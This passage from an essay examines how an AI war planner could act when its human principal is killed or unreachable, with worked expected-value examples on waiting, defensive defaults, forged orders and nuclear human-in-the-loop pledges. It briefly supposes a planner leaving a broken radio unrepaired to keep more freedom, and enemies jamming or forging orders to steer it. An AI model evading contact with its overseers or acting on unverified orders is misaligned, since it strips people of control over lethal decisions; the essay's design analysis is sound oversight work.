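Iran had a lawful successor within days, but it is less clear whether commanders could reach him. Press reports in March described the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, as injured and out of contact with them. Foreign Minister Araghchi said on March 15 that he was in good health and "fully managing the country" (Bernama's *Iran's Supreme Leader 'in Good Health, Fully Managing Country,' Foreign Minister Says* (2026)). After another strike killed the senior official Ali Larijani, Araghchi said that the system had "continued to work" even without the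 old leader (Dawn, 2026). Iran's quick choice of a new leader supports that claim, but it doesn't show who was giving the orders in March.

### What a successor's answer is worth

Suppose a missile kills the president during the island war. If nobody will ever reply, asking a question has no value of information, and the planner must rely on the probabilities it already had. If those are 0.6 for restoring the border (aim A) and 0.4 for removing the neighbor's government (aim B), it would choose the limited strike, worth 40.

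Now suppose the vice president is alive but will be out of contact for ten hours. If the planner gives the vice president's aims the same probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, a clear answer is still worth 28. If each hour of delay loses 5, waiting loses 50, so the planner should act. If each hour loses only 2, waiting loses 20, so the planner should wait. The longest worthwhile wait is 5.6 hours at the higher rate and 14 hours at the lower rate.

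The planner may also not know whether the vice president survived. If each hour of waiting loses 2, a ten-hour wait is worthwhile only if the chance of getting an answer is above 20/28, or about 71 percent.

Before a war begins, governments can reduce the losses that each hour of waiting for an answer would cause. A submarine that nobody can find loses little by waiting, and Gower notes that British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, American policy lets a president "ride out" a nuclear attack and respond with surviving forces, which allows time to rule out a false alarm. On the island, the planner could move ships out of missile range and spread aircraft over more airfields, so that a late answer would still be useful.

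The old probabilities may also be wrong by then, because killing a president can change a government's aims. The survivors might want the neighbor's government gone, or they might want peace on any terms, so the planner shouldn't assume they want revenge.

### Whose aim counts

In an assistance game, the aim belongs to one person. But a government continues after its president is killed, so the people who build the planner have to decide whether the planner should pursue the dead president's aims or the successor's.

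Suppose the president clearly chose aim B the day before being killed, and the broad campaign on the mainland is ready. It is uncertain whether the vice president shares that aim or wants aim A. By the vice president's preferences, the campaign is better than the limited strike only if the chance that the vice president wants B is above about 70 percent, the same threshold as before. If the planner serves the successor, uncertainty about the successor's aim can be a good reason not to launch, even when the dead president's aim is certain.

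One argument for still following a dead president's orders is that if orders lapsed when the person who gave them died, an enemy could cancel an attack by killing one person. It could even choose to kill a leader whose successor was known to want peace. Another argument is that voters chose the president and may never have heard of the cabinet member who ends up in charge.

But the successor has to govern afterward, answer to the public and live with the consequences of the war. The successor may also know things the president never learned, such as how many people the missile killed. Eisenhower's instructions expired once a commander could reach a successor, so the successor's judgment took priority. The wishes in the British letters take effect after the leader's death, but only when the deputies have presumably died too.

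Both precedents are consistent with the rule that a dead leader's orders stand until a lawful successor can replace them. An AI planner should follow the same rule, except that it should not begin an irreversible attack ordered by a president who has since died unless that president had stated in writing that the order should survive. Limits should survive automatically, because a successor can lift a ban on bombing the capital but can't undo the bombing.

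### Stop, continue or defend

Until a successor speaks, the planner could stop, keep following the last leader's intent, or take only reversible defensive steps. Suppose the president approved the limited strike before dying, and the vice president will answer clearly in ten hours. Defensive steps, such as moving ships and jamming the neighbor's radar, would halve the loss from waiting (an invented figure).

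| Default rule | Worth if delay loses 5 an hour | Worth if delay loses 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, then follow the answer | 68 − 50 = 18 | 68 − 20 = 48 |
| Continue with the limited strike | 40 | 40 |
| Defend, then follow the answer | 68 − 25 = 43 | 68 − 10 = 58 |

Defending is the best option in both columns, but only by a small margin when delay does a lot of harm. Continuing would be better in the first column if the defensive steps prevented less than 44 percent of the loss, or if the silence lasted 20 hours instead of ten, which would reduce the value of defending to 18.

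These figures don't account for an enemy who knows the rule. If the planner stops whenever it loses contact, the neighbor can halt a blockade by jamming the radio each time a convoy sails. A forged report of the president's death would have the same effect. Despite this weakness, stopping is still the best protection against a faulty planner.

A planner that keeps acting on the last intent it received gives the neighbor less reason to jam communications or kill leaders, because the operation goes ahead anyway. But anyone who wants the war to go on, such as a hard-line faction or a third country, could jam a real order to cease fire. They could also forge one order to widen the war and then cut the link so that nobody could correct the order.

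Under the defensive rule, jamming gives the neighbor some time, perhaps enough to land reinforcements. A forged order to attack achieves nothing while the planner can't confirm it. The neighbor could still fake an attack to provoke a response, and shooting down an airliner in self-defense can't be undone. The planner would need separate permission to use force against an attack in progress, with strict rules about what counts as one.

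The rules also affect the planner's incentive to restore contact. If a rule gives the planner more freedom during a silence than after an answer, a planner that predicts a refusal has a reason to leave the radio broken. The defensive rule gives it less freedom during a silence, so it has a reason to repair the link.

### Forged orders

Gower explains that in Britain, two authenticated operators handle a firing order at every stage after the prime minister gives it. A planner at a headquarters can usually call back to check an order, but a submarine captain can't because the submarine stays silent to avoid detection, so the message has to include proof that it is genuine.

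Suppose somebody claiming to be the vice president orders the broad campaign. The campaign is worth 80 if the order is real and −100 if it is forged, and an hour of checking loses 5. If the order is real with probability *g*, the planner's choices are worth

- obey at once: 80*g* − 100(1 − *g*)
- check first: 80*g* − 5

Checking an order is better if the chance of a forgery is above 5 percent, or above 2 percent if an hour's delay loses only 2. After a strike on the capital, with strangers suddenly issuing orders, few officers could be that sure that an order was genuine.

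If the order is to stop, the planner should instead pause first and check afterward, because an unnecessary pause loses 5 an hour, while ignoring a real order could prolong a war. An enemy could exploit this by sending a forged order every hour, so headquarters would have to change its codes after the first forgery.

Silence alone should never trigger an attack. Strategic Air Command's two conditions were harder to fake than one, because an enemy would have had to both cut communications and imitate a nuclear attack. Perimeter also checked for several signs, and Thompson says the Soviets kept it secret partly because the Americans might otherwise have found a way to trick it.

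A reasonable arrangement for the island war would apply the defensive rule for a limited time, then pass authority to a named officer rather than to the planner. The officer might still choose badly, but a person would be responsible for the choice. The president would have left that officer a letter listing the deputies, the orders that should stay in force and the places nobody may strike, including any country acting as a mediator.

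### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over their use, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear command and control*. In October 2025 an American diplomat told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Wikipedia adds that the diplomat reaffirmed a similar commitment made with Britain and France, and that Congress has enacted the same language. A British minister has since told Parliament that the prime minister still has sole control of Britain's weapons, even as the country works more closely with France (UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*).

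The American wording is broad enough to cover the information a president receives as well as the launch. But it refers to decisions by the president, so it doesn't settle what should happen if no president can decide. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any American predelegation was still in effect. A human in the loop may also have little information. The officer in Perimeter's bunker would have counted as a human in the loop while knowing almost nothing about the war above.

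None of these commitments covers conventional weapons, so an AI planner that sank the neighbor's fleet while the president could not be reached would not violate any of them.
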